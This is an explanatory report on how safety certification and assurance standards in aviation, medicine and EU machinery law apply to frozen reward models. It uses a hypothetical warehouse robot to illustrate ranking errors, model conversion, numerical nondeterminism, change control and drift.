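# Certifying frozen learned components, such as reward models, under safety standards

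## The basics of safety certification and reward models

In safety certification, a public authority, or a body acting for one, examines a manufacturer's evidence and decides whether a product such as an airliner or a medical pump is safe enough to use. For software, the usual methods assume that engineers wrote the code from a list of requirements, so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it.

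A learned component breaks that assumption. It consists of parameters fitted to data, which determine its behaviour, and the code that runs them, and nobody can identify which parameter fulfils a particular requirement. One example is a reward model, which scores outputs, actions or plans, usually after training on human comparisons. Developers use reward models to train other systems, especially chatbots, and sometimes to choose among options while a product is running. After training, they can freeze the model so that its parameters stop changing, then test it separately from the rest of the system, as they would a valve. An assessor judging the result will start from concepts developed in older industries, the first of which is the hazard.

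### From a hazard to a requirement on one part

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on applying safety engineering methods to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

A hypothetical robot carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work. All figures given for it below are invented. The robot's moving mass is a hazard, and driving into a worker is a hazardous event. From these, engineers derive a system requirement, such as that the robot must not enter an aisle with a person in it. They then assign requirements to the parts. The sensors must detect a person at a certain distance, the brakes must stop a loaded robot within a certain distance, and the route-planning software must not choose a route through an occupied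 aisle when a clear one exists.

Aircraft developers follow the same top-down process, with more documentation. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) explains that they derive requirements for each software function from a safety analysis of the aircraft and its systems. The software team restates these as high-level requirements and refines them step by step into code. Rushby also reports that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out. This record is worrying for anyone assuring a reward model, because often nobody has written down what the model is required to do, and the closest substitute is a large set of human judgements.

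### Integrity levels

Engineers put effort into a part in proportion to the harm it could do. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and gives an acceptable probability for each.

| Failure condition | Typical effect on people | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
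|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

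Aircraft designers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Under this rule, a reward model whose error alone could kill someone would be unacceptable however rarely it erred, and the designers would have to add another safeguard.

Software is hard to fit into such a table. Rushby recounts that certifiers at first treated aircraft software like mechanical and analogue parts and established its reliability by statistical testing. By the late 1970s, programs were becoming complex enough that certifiers also had to consider design errors. Unlike wear, a design error is present from the first flight, and it has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The FAA still considers exhaustive testing appropriate for simple systems, but it may be impossible for complex ones because nobody can list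 all their states. Applicants may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible effects of a malfunction are worse.

An integrity level is a grade on that scale of rigour. Aviation uses the development assurance level (DAL), which for software runs from A, the strictest, to E. According to Rushby, the 1993 edition of the main software guideline, DO-178B, lists 66 objectives. Level A software must meet all of them, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28. People independent of the development team must carry out some of the objectives. General industry uses the safety integrity level (SIL), and the car industry has its own version, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), defined in the standard ISO 26262. In Feakins and colleagues'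 account of SILs, a risk assessment first sets the target level, and engineers then work out how much risk reduction that level requires and how to achieve it. Feakins and colleagues also mention that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

"Level A" mostly records how much checking the developers did and why they did that much, rather than a measured property of the software. The level also depends on the rest of the system. If a separate sensor and brake would stop the warehouse robot before it reached a person, an error in the route software would do less harm, which could justify a lower level.

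### What gets verified, and what gets a certificate

The FAA distinguishes validation from verification. Developers *validate* requirements by checking whether they are complete and correct, and *verify* a design by checking whether it meets them. For the robot, verification would include driving it through test layouts to see whether it ever picks an occupied aisle. To validate the requirement, developers would check whether "occupied aisle" was the right thing to forbid, given that a worker can step out of the far end of an aisle that looks empty.

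Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, for measuring performance on data set aside to choose among versions of a model. A high score on such data gives no evidence that the model's requirements were right, so safety engineers and machine-learning engineers can agree that a model "passed validation" and mean different things.

Certification applies to the product, such as an aircraft type. When a manufacturer submits a new aircraft type, the authority and the manufacturer first settle which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. The FAA recognises DO-178C, the current software guideline, as one acceptable way to show compliance for the software. Instead of its own certificate, a component can have assurance, a body of evidence that the product's certification can draw on.

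Rushby notes that the top claim for a whole system is usually safety, whereas for software it is correctness, meaning that the running code does what the system requirements call for. The phrase "a certified reward model" is therefore imprecise. An assessor looking at the component alone could say at most that it meets certain stated requirements, and somebody else has to show that a product containing it is safe.

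### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It has a claim about a property of the system, evidence about how the system was designed, built and tested, and an argument for why this evidence is enough to support the claim. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Guidelines such as DO-178C mainly specify what developers must show and leave the argument unstated. An assurance case states the argument so that critics can challenge it. The argument is not a proof, because testers cannot run every path through even a moderately sized program, so reviewers have to judge whether the claim is supported well enough.

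Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory there in 1965. Early cases were narratives about a plant and its design. This approach stopped working in the late 1970s, when Britain considered an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for safety-critical shutdown. According to Rushby, engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from evidence to goal.

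Safety cases spread more widely after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Cullen wanted the safety case to assure the operators first and the regulator second. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, but it is hard to say how much of the fall safety cases caused. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and found that evidence of effectiveness was a problem across them. It also reports the criticism that safety cases have at times encouraged box-ticking and so contributed to accidents.

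DO-178C lets a developer use an alternative method if the developer can justify it, and it names an assurance case as one way to present the justification. This gives developers at least a starting point for certifying learned components that fit none of the usual objectives.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to give a chatbot's answer 7.3 out of 10 and mean the same thing by it a week later. They find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So developers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record the choice, and fit a model that would have predicted it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. The scores of outputs *a* and *b* give a predicted probability:

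P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

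The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) points out that it came from matching players in games. The model is not specific to text. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies it to trajectories, the recorded courses of an agent's behaviour, which is close to what a route-choosing robot needs. That paper fits a separate reward model for each user. One reason to do this is that the standard version assumes that a single number can express what people want, that preferences are never circular, and that it makes no difference who did the judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice. For example, one warehouse worker may care about speed while another cares about blocked exits, and a model trained on both workers' judgments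 will learn a blend that neither of them chose.

Adding a constant c to every score for a given prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the difference (r(*a*) + c) − (r(*b*) + c) is still r(*a*) − r(*b*). Two paths with scores of 2.1 and 0.4 fit the human choices exactly as well as the same paths with scores of 102.1 and 100.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. The trained network does output a definite number, but the comparisons did not determine where its zero lies.

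Comparison data alone cannot give meaning to the threshold in a safety rule such as "drive only if the score exceeds 3". It also cannot show that a path scoring 5 in one aisle is better than a path scoring 4 in another. If every available path is dangerous, one of them still ranks highest and may get a high score.

There are ways to give a reward model's scores a fixed zero point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes outcome reward models, which train on labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. These models convert the score directly into a probability of correctness, so adding a constant to every score would change the predictions. Engineers could also include a fixed reference option in the comparisons, such as standing still, and subtract its score from the others. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change these differences, but they would still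 reflect what people preferred, and in a busy warehouse people may prefer the path that gets the shelf delivered.

Sun argues that a reward model used for later optimisation only has to rank outputs correctly. Requirements for reward models trained on comparisons are therefore better stated in terms of how the models rank outputs than in terms of the absolute scores they assign.

### The robot and its scorer

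In the hypothetical warehouse, a planner proposes 64 candidate paths for each job, and a frozen reward model scores them all. The robot drives the path with the highest score. Before delivery, the testers had a test set of 10,000 candidate paths, each drawn independently from the planner's ordinary output, and people had marked which were dangerous.

The most important error is a *severe overrating*, in which the reward model scores a dangerous path above every good path for the same job. This assumes the planner found at least one good path. The definition depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them cannot create or hide such an error.

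Ordinary accuracy figures can hide it well. Suppose that one of the 64 candidate paths is dangerous and the other 63 are good. If the reward model ranks the dangerous path first and orders the rest perfectly, the robot drives the dangerous path, but the model gets only 63 of the 2,016 pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 96.9%.

Narrow claims about the reward model seem more promising for an assessor to sign off than broad ones. For example, an assessor might certify that the file in the robot is the one that was tested, or that severe overratings are rarer than some stated rate among candidate paths like those in the test set. "The robot is safe" is a claim about the whole product, including its brakes, sensors and floor markings, and "the reward model is correct" can't be assessed without a written requirement. Even a certified rate of overrating has a limitation, because the robot drives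 whichever of 64 candidates the reward model scored highest, not a random one, and this selection favors any path that the model overrates.

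## What freezing a model fixes and what it leaves open

Freezing the warehouse robot's reward model lets an assessor certify, at a minimum, that the file in the robot is the one the testers examined, because anyone can compare an unchanging file with a stored copy. A matching file does not guarantee that the robot will behave as it did in the tests, because its behavior depends on more than the file. Regulators also have several terms for a model that no longer learns, and not all of them mean the same thing.

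### Frozen, learned, offline-trained and locked

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a frozen model "learned AI". Its parameters stay fixed in operation, so the developer can complete the safety assurance before the aircraft flies. "Learning AI" keeps changing in service. Nobody can assess each version separately, so the assurance has to cover the learning process, and the FAA regards that kind of assurance as a research topic.

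The FAA avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think "online" meant connected to the internet, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "offline". According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first accept only models developed by offline supervised learning, meaning that developers train them before deployment on examples with known answers. A reward model fits this description fairly well, since its training data are pairs of outputs with a recorded human choice. A policy trained against it by reinforcement learning does not, and EASA has yet to fully address that kind of training.

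"Offline" describes only when the learning happened, so EASA also expects the inference model to be static and under configuration control, with engineers recording and approving every change. The inference model is the converted and compiled version that runs in the product.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Freezing is a weaker requirement, because a frozen model does not change with use but can still give different results for the same input. Its outputs can vary between different hardware, or even on the same hardware under a different load.

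Other industries have also been wary of models that keep learning in service. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) reports that, as of 2021, a UN working group on vehicle rules had reached a preliminary consensus that cars should not keep learning after approval. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes the view that functional safety standards forbid or strongly discourage such learning, because it amounts to software reconfiguring itself while it runs. In most of these settings, freezing a model at least meets a condition for starting the assessment. For machinery in the European Union, it is unclear whether freezing makes any legal difference.

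### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). For six categories of product, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess conformity. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists these categories, two of which concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour".

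The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the phrase broadly, explicitly including pre-trained neural networks with fixed parameters and reinforcement learning algorithms frozen after training. It argues that the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, and that a model is no more predictable because it learned in a laboratory. *UK machinery legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, also concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. But it describes the related safety requirements in terms of a machine that "adapts and learns" during operation, which is hard to apply to a frozen model.

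Metalltechnische Industrie (2026), an Austrian industry association, takes the opposite position in slides from June 2026. Citing recital 55 of the Regulation, it tells manufacturers that fully trained AI does not fall into the two categories. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, also treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning. He worries that a robot could learn new behaviour that the risk assessment behind its certification does not cover, which could only happen if the robot learned after the assessment.

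Both sides have a commercial interest, since Intertek sells AI assurance services and the association's members would have to pay for assessments. On the wording alone, the narrow reading seems stronger, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if every trained model counted as self-evolving. The drafting history weakly supports this reading too. *AI at work* (2021) describes the original proposal as requiring a notified body for AI-based safety functions in general, and the final text is narrower. But the legislators may have meant only to exclude AI that doesn't learn at all, such as hand-written rules.

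The law's purpose gives the broad reading some support. Mahler notes that recital 54 lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for the stricter rules. A frozen neural network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning.

The European Commission has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions, a vendor of compliance software, reported on 11 November 2026 in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Machinery Expert Group had approved four chapters of the Commission's official guide on 5 November. The chapters cover cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The group drafting the official guide had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

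The classification also affects duties under the EU's AI Act. Mahler explains that an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk under that Act if the Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the two laws fit together. Under Articles 2 and 3, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will move into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer who wrongly assumes that a frozen model is exempt could miss both the assessment and these later requirements. If a learned component in a machine performs a safety function, it is therefore safer to plan for assessment by a notified body until the Commission or a court says otherwise.

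### What else has to stay the same

Engineers can check that a file is unchanged by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does. Checking the weights this way is easy, but they are only part of what determines the robot's choice. All of the following changes would leave the hash of the weights the same.

| What should stay fixed | A change that leaves the weights alone | Possible result |
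|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | A sensor driver reports centimetres instead of metres | The model receives distances 100 times too large |
| Prompt or template, for a scorer built on a language model | Somebody rewords the instructions placed around each answer | The same answer gets a different score |
| Thresholds and tie rules | On a tie, the robot takes the first path in the list instead of stopping | The same scores lead to a different action |
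| Number format | 16-bit numbers replace 32-bit numbers | Close scores become equal |
| Compiler and software libraries | An update adds numbers in a different order | The last digits of some scores change |
| Hardware and batch size | The robot scores 8 paths at a time instead of 64 | The last digits of some scores change |

Errors in the upper rows of the table are usually larger than those in the lower rows, and ordinary maintenance can introduce them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same openly published language models have performed differently depending on which company ran them, and that this is consistent with the companies using different templates, number formats and serving software. A certificate that named only the weights would have covered all of those services.

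It therefore makes sense to freeze the weights together with the code around them, the settings and the hardware they run on, and to give the whole bundle one version number.

### From the trained model to the inference model

Models are usually trained on large graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre, while a robot or an aircraft has a small computer with limited memory and power. The model has to go through several conversions before it can run on the smaller computer.

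Engineers first *export* the model by writing its parameters and its sequence of operations to a file that other software can read. Some networks run differently during training, for example with parts randomly switched off, so the exported file must contain the version meant for use. If the target computer doesn't support an operation, the engineers have to replace it with something equivalent or nearly so.

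They may then *quantise* the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. If the quantised format has steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.803 becomes the integer 80, which the running network treats as 0.80. Rounding to the nearest step moves each weight by at most 0.005, but the errors across a network's many weights can add up as well as cancel. After quantisation, the weights in the robot differ from those that training produced, even though both files are frozen.

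The next step is *compilation*, in which a compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip, often merging operations or rearranging additions so that the model runs faster. Finally, engineers load the result into the product and connect it to the real sensors and planning software.

EASA's objective LM-06, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires developers to document these transformations and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. Developers usually start by running the trained model and the inference model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The outputs will rarely match exactly after quantisation, so the developers need to justify a tolerance.

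For a reward model, they can derive it from the ranking. Call the trained model's score r and the inference model's score r′, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε on a set of paths. If path *a* leads path *b* by more than 2ε before conversion, it still leads afterwards:

r′(*a*) − r′(*b*) ≥ (r(*a*) − ε) − (r(*b*) + ε) = r(*a*) − r(*b*) − 2ε > 0

Suppose the testers run both versions of the warehouse model on their 10,000 test paths, and the largest difference in score is 0.02. Any two of those paths that score more than 0.04 apart keep their order, so only closer pairs need individual checks. The largest difference is much better evidence here than the average, because an average difference of 0.001 could come from 9,999 perfect matches and one path whose score was wrong by 10 points. However, paths outside the test set could still differ by more than 0.02.

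Some conversion errors appear only in the assembled system. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, under which developers must assess the inference model's fidelity after integration, because they cannot establish it by examining the individual software and hardware items. The FAA has been concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the deployed model too little. Developers could address this concern by repeating the main tests on the inference model, running on the real hardware. They would then need the equivalence check only for evidence they could not collect there, such as results from millions of simulated jobs run in a data centre.

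### When fixed weights give different outputs

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258. Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.

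A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the size and shape of the job, and this order can change the last digit of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output can vary even under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, though many users assume that greedy decoding makes it reproducible. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the rest of the text may then diverge because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

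In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified a lack of *batch invariance* as a primary reason why most language-model services seem nondeterministic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). A service processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the numerical result for one request can depend on the size of the batch. The same prompt may therefore get different answers depending on how many other people are using the service. GPU routines written to keep the order of addition fixed can remove this effect, and systems using them have produced outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs and changing batches.

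*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 settings that combined different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. The outputs differed between settings, and the paper recommends 32-bit numbers for reproducible results. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware, model and prompt the same and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. The output still changed. They then tried recomputing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision whenever the leading tokens had close scores. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly by 22 to 36 percentage points and took about 4% more time. The benefit vanished at batch sizes of 8 or more, because errors from earlier layers dominated.

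Estimates of how much this matters vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests fluctuated by double-digit percentages between runs that should have been identical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, in which differences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. These findings are compatible, since changing one early token can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

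A reward model that returns a single score has no long text in which a small error can grow. A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is more exposed. For the warehouse model, the main danger is a near tie, and the undetermined zero point of its scores matters here. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but BF16 has coarser steps for larger numbers, so 2.1 and 2.0 remain distinct while 102.1 and 102.0 both become 102. The robot's choice then depends on the programmers' rule for ties.

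Numerical noise of this size is unlikely to make a good reward model dangerous. Swapping two good paths does no harm, and the noise can swap a good path with a dangerous one only if the model already scored the dangerous path almost as high as the best alternative. Testers can allow for this by counting a dangerous path as a failure whenever its score comes within the measured noise of the best good path. The loss of reproducibility matters more to investigators, who may be unable to recreate the choice that led to an accident unless the robot recorded its scores. DGUV Forum (2025), a German journal on workplace safety, is more sceptical, arguing that classical methods cannot give a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, partly because tiny changes in conditions make systems that are deterministic at their core look nondeterministic from outside.

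### Which changes void the evidence

Developers will eventually want to change something in the frozen bundle. Under EASA's approach, any change to the inference platform or the development environment requires an impact analysis to determine which assurance objectives the developer must revisit. Earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The FAA allows manufacturers to record data in service and train an updated version, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often manufacturers can update.

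How much testing a change requires depends on what the old tests measured. New weights invalidate practically every measurement of the model's behaviour, even after slight fine-tuning, because nobody can tell from the changed parameters which outputs will change. A new compiler is less serious. If the scores on all the test paths are bit-identical, most of the old evidence still looks relevant. Otherwise, the developers can apply the 2ε test. A new threshold doesn't change the scores, so testers can work out the new decisions from their records.

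Updating the planner is the easiest change to overlook, because the reward model's file, hash and scores for any given path all stay the same. But the updated planner proposes different paths. The 10,000 paths in the held-out test came from the old planner, so the measured error rate may no longer apply.

In the EU, responsibility can also pass to whoever makes the change. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that the Machinery Regulation now defines "substantial modification" and that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A warehouse operator who retrained the reward model on its own workers' judgments could take on some of a manufacturer's duties.

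Full re-approval for every update would be slow and could leave a worse model in service while a better one waited. To avoid this, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, under explicit authority Congress gave it in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

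A similar plan for the warehouse robot might allow monthly retraining on new comparisons from the same site, with the same network design and sensors. The manufacturer could release a new version only if severe overratings stayed below a set rate on freshly collected test paths. A new type of sensor would fall outside the plan and need its own approval. Each released model would still be frozen, but the regulator would have approved the procedure for replacing it.

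This works only if developers can describe the changes beforehand. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* similarly requires that the provider of a system that keeps learning be able to foresee and determine in advance how its performance will change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, finds that the update becomes what needs approval, and that robot-safety standards give no clear way to recertify a machine as it evolves. It also observes that changes outside the weights, such as an edit to a reward written as code, are easier to audit.

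### Drift

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers are often wrong to freeze reinforcement learning systems at all. They describe four ways in which the world departs from the training data after deployment, and all four could affect the warehouse:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. Workers may learn which aisles the robots use and crowd into the others.
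- Conditions change for outside reasons, as when floors and wheels wear down.
- Goals change. The site may adopt a new rule about keeping fire exits clear, while the reward model still reflects the old preferences.
- New situations arise that no finite training set contained.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that a system should keep learning if it is too limited to find the best possible policy and still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They point to Cursor Tab, a code-completion product that its developers retrain and redeploy every 1.5 to 2 hours. The developers reported a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its driver-matching system learn from live results and reported more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Behdin and colleagues also respond to the safety argument for freezing, arguing that a fixed policy will either degrade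 unsafely or need human intervention, and that both carry risks.

Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this degradation with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that continues to learn keeps working. The commercial examples are weaker evidence for safety-critical machines, because a bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, while a machine that takes a bad route could maim a worker. Lyft's team wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and ran extensive live experiments before the global launch.

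Assurance practice already has a procedure for drift. The FAA expects developers to consider all the conditions a product will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the manufacturer handles this through the same in-service safety programme that covers conventional systems, and can train and assure a new version. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt. They object that people decide when to retrain, but an assessor would consider this a strength, because someone tests the new version before it can hurt anybody. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model does more harm by growing stale between reviewed updates or by making bad updates that nobody reviewed. The pendulum example shows only the first kind of harm. The FAA warns of the second, since a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance.

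The case for continual learning is even weaker for the reward model. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that have a reliable reward signal after deployment. A policy may get that signal from a reward model, but the reward model would need another source, such as people who keep judging paths. The robot drives only one of the 64 candidates for each job, so nobody observes what would have happened on the other 63.

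A frozen reward model can also help engineers notice drift. If the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks over several months while the rest of the bundle stays the same, the cause must lie in the warehouse or its sensors, because the model hasn't changed. Engineers can't use the scores to find dangers that the model never learned to recognise, such as a newly installed glass door. To find those, people have to label a fresh sample of paths at regular intervals and compare the model's error rate with the one measured before delivery.

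## What each industry's standards require of a fixed model

### Why DO-178C does not fit

DO-178C depends on the links between requirements and code. Reviewers trace from requirements to code to check that the code implements every requirement, and from code back to requirements to check that every line serves a requirement, which helps them find unrequested functions.

If programmers had written the warehouse robot's scorer by hand, they might have implemented the requirement to avoid occupied aisles in a few lines that compare each path with a list of detected people. A reviewer could read and test those lines. In the learned scorer, thousands of weights may contribute to avoiding occupied aisles, and the same weights affect how it scores tight corners and long detours. A reviewer can't trace any single weight to a requirement or identify a particular weight as unnecessary.

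SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether existing aviation standards are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, published the joint document as ER-022. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review concluded that established methods cannot provide enough confidence on their own. Its committee later described the problem more exactly in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a new standard. A machine develops a learned model's low-level design, which engineers can neither understand directly nor trace to the functions the aircraft needs.

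This gap covers only the part of the chain between what the robot needs and the network's weights. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a long but exact list of arithmetic operations. Programmers can write requirements for the code that performs them, and reviewers can trace and test that code in the usual way. The new standard would leave DO-178C unchanged for this work.

The size of the gap also depends on the inputs. The NASA study *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls traceability a known gap for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. When a model receives only a few physical measurements, such as airspeed and altitude, developers can easily relate each input to a stated operating condition. A scorer that received ten named quantities for each path would therefore be easier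 to assure than one that received camera images.

Agogino and colleagues also suggest treating the training data as examples of the required behaviour. On this view, each human comparison used to train a reward model is a requirement that one output score higher than another. A careless judgement is a faulty requirement, and a model that learns it perfectly will reproduce the fault. Most of the newer documents therefore cover the data as thoroughly as the network.

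### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each part, the code is at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through tests of the part, the subsystem and the aircraft. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, with one dip for training a model and another for putting it into the product. The W came from EASA's joint research with the Swiss company Daedalean, which their *CoDANN II* continued.

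The steps run as follows:

1. Derive requirements for the learned component from those for the system.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the network design, the training method and the performance measures.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. Convert the trained model into the inference model.
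7. Verify the inference model and integrate it into the product.
8. Check independently that the earlier verification of the data and the learning was sound.
9. Verify the component against its requirements from step 1.

A developer who stopped at step 5 would have evidence only about the model as it runs in a data centre. Steps 6 and 7 cover the conversions needed to run it on the robot, which can change its scores.

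EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) sets out the detailed objectives. It defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and be robust, which means maintaining performance when inputs are disturbed or unusual.

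The first objectives, numbered DA-01 to DA-07, apply before training. The developer plans the process and writes down the component's safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements. For the warehouse scorer, a safety requirement might limit the rate of severe overratings, in which a dangerous path outscores every good one. The operational requirements must cover detecting inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) and recording data for investigators.

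Objective DA-03 requires the developer to define the ODD by giving ranges for parameters such as aisle width or light level. The range for one parameter may depend on another. For example, the permitted speed might be lower on a wet floor. The component's domain may also be narrower than the system's. If the robot has to work in the dark but the scorer only works above a certain light level, something else has to control the robot below that level.

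These parameters describe a place better than they describe a reward model's inputs. A different planner would propose different paths in the same aisles, so a useful ODD for the scorer would have to include the planner's version and the kinds of path it produces.

Under DA-04, the developer sets data quality requirements that cover where each item came from, how people labelled it, whether it was corrupted in storage, and whether the whole set represents the intended use. For a reward model, the labelling requirement would need to specify who made the comparisons, what instructions they had, and what happened when they disagreed. The training, validation and test sets must be independent, although EASA might tolerate some overlap in low-criticality applications. Experts then review the requirements and the ODD for errors and omissions under DA-07.

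Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several objectives that apply later. DM-07 and DM-08 require the developer to verify the data against the quality requirements. LM-02 and LM-05 concern choosing performance measures and testing the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. LM-04 requires quantified bounds on generalisation, which are limits on how much worse the model could do in service than in development.

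Suppose the warehouse scorer severely overrates 0.8% of the jobs in its training data and 1.1% of those in its test data, a measured gap of 0.3 percentage points. To meet LM-04, the developer has to justify a bound on the gap for untested jobs, which requires arguing how well the test jobs represent later ones. Justifying such a bound is among the harder objectives to satisfy, and EASA limits criticality partly because accepted methods are lacking.

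### What EASA will accept

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components whose items are all at development assurance level (DAL) C or lower. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA also rules out lowering the level of an item inside a learned component on the grounds that another part backs it up.

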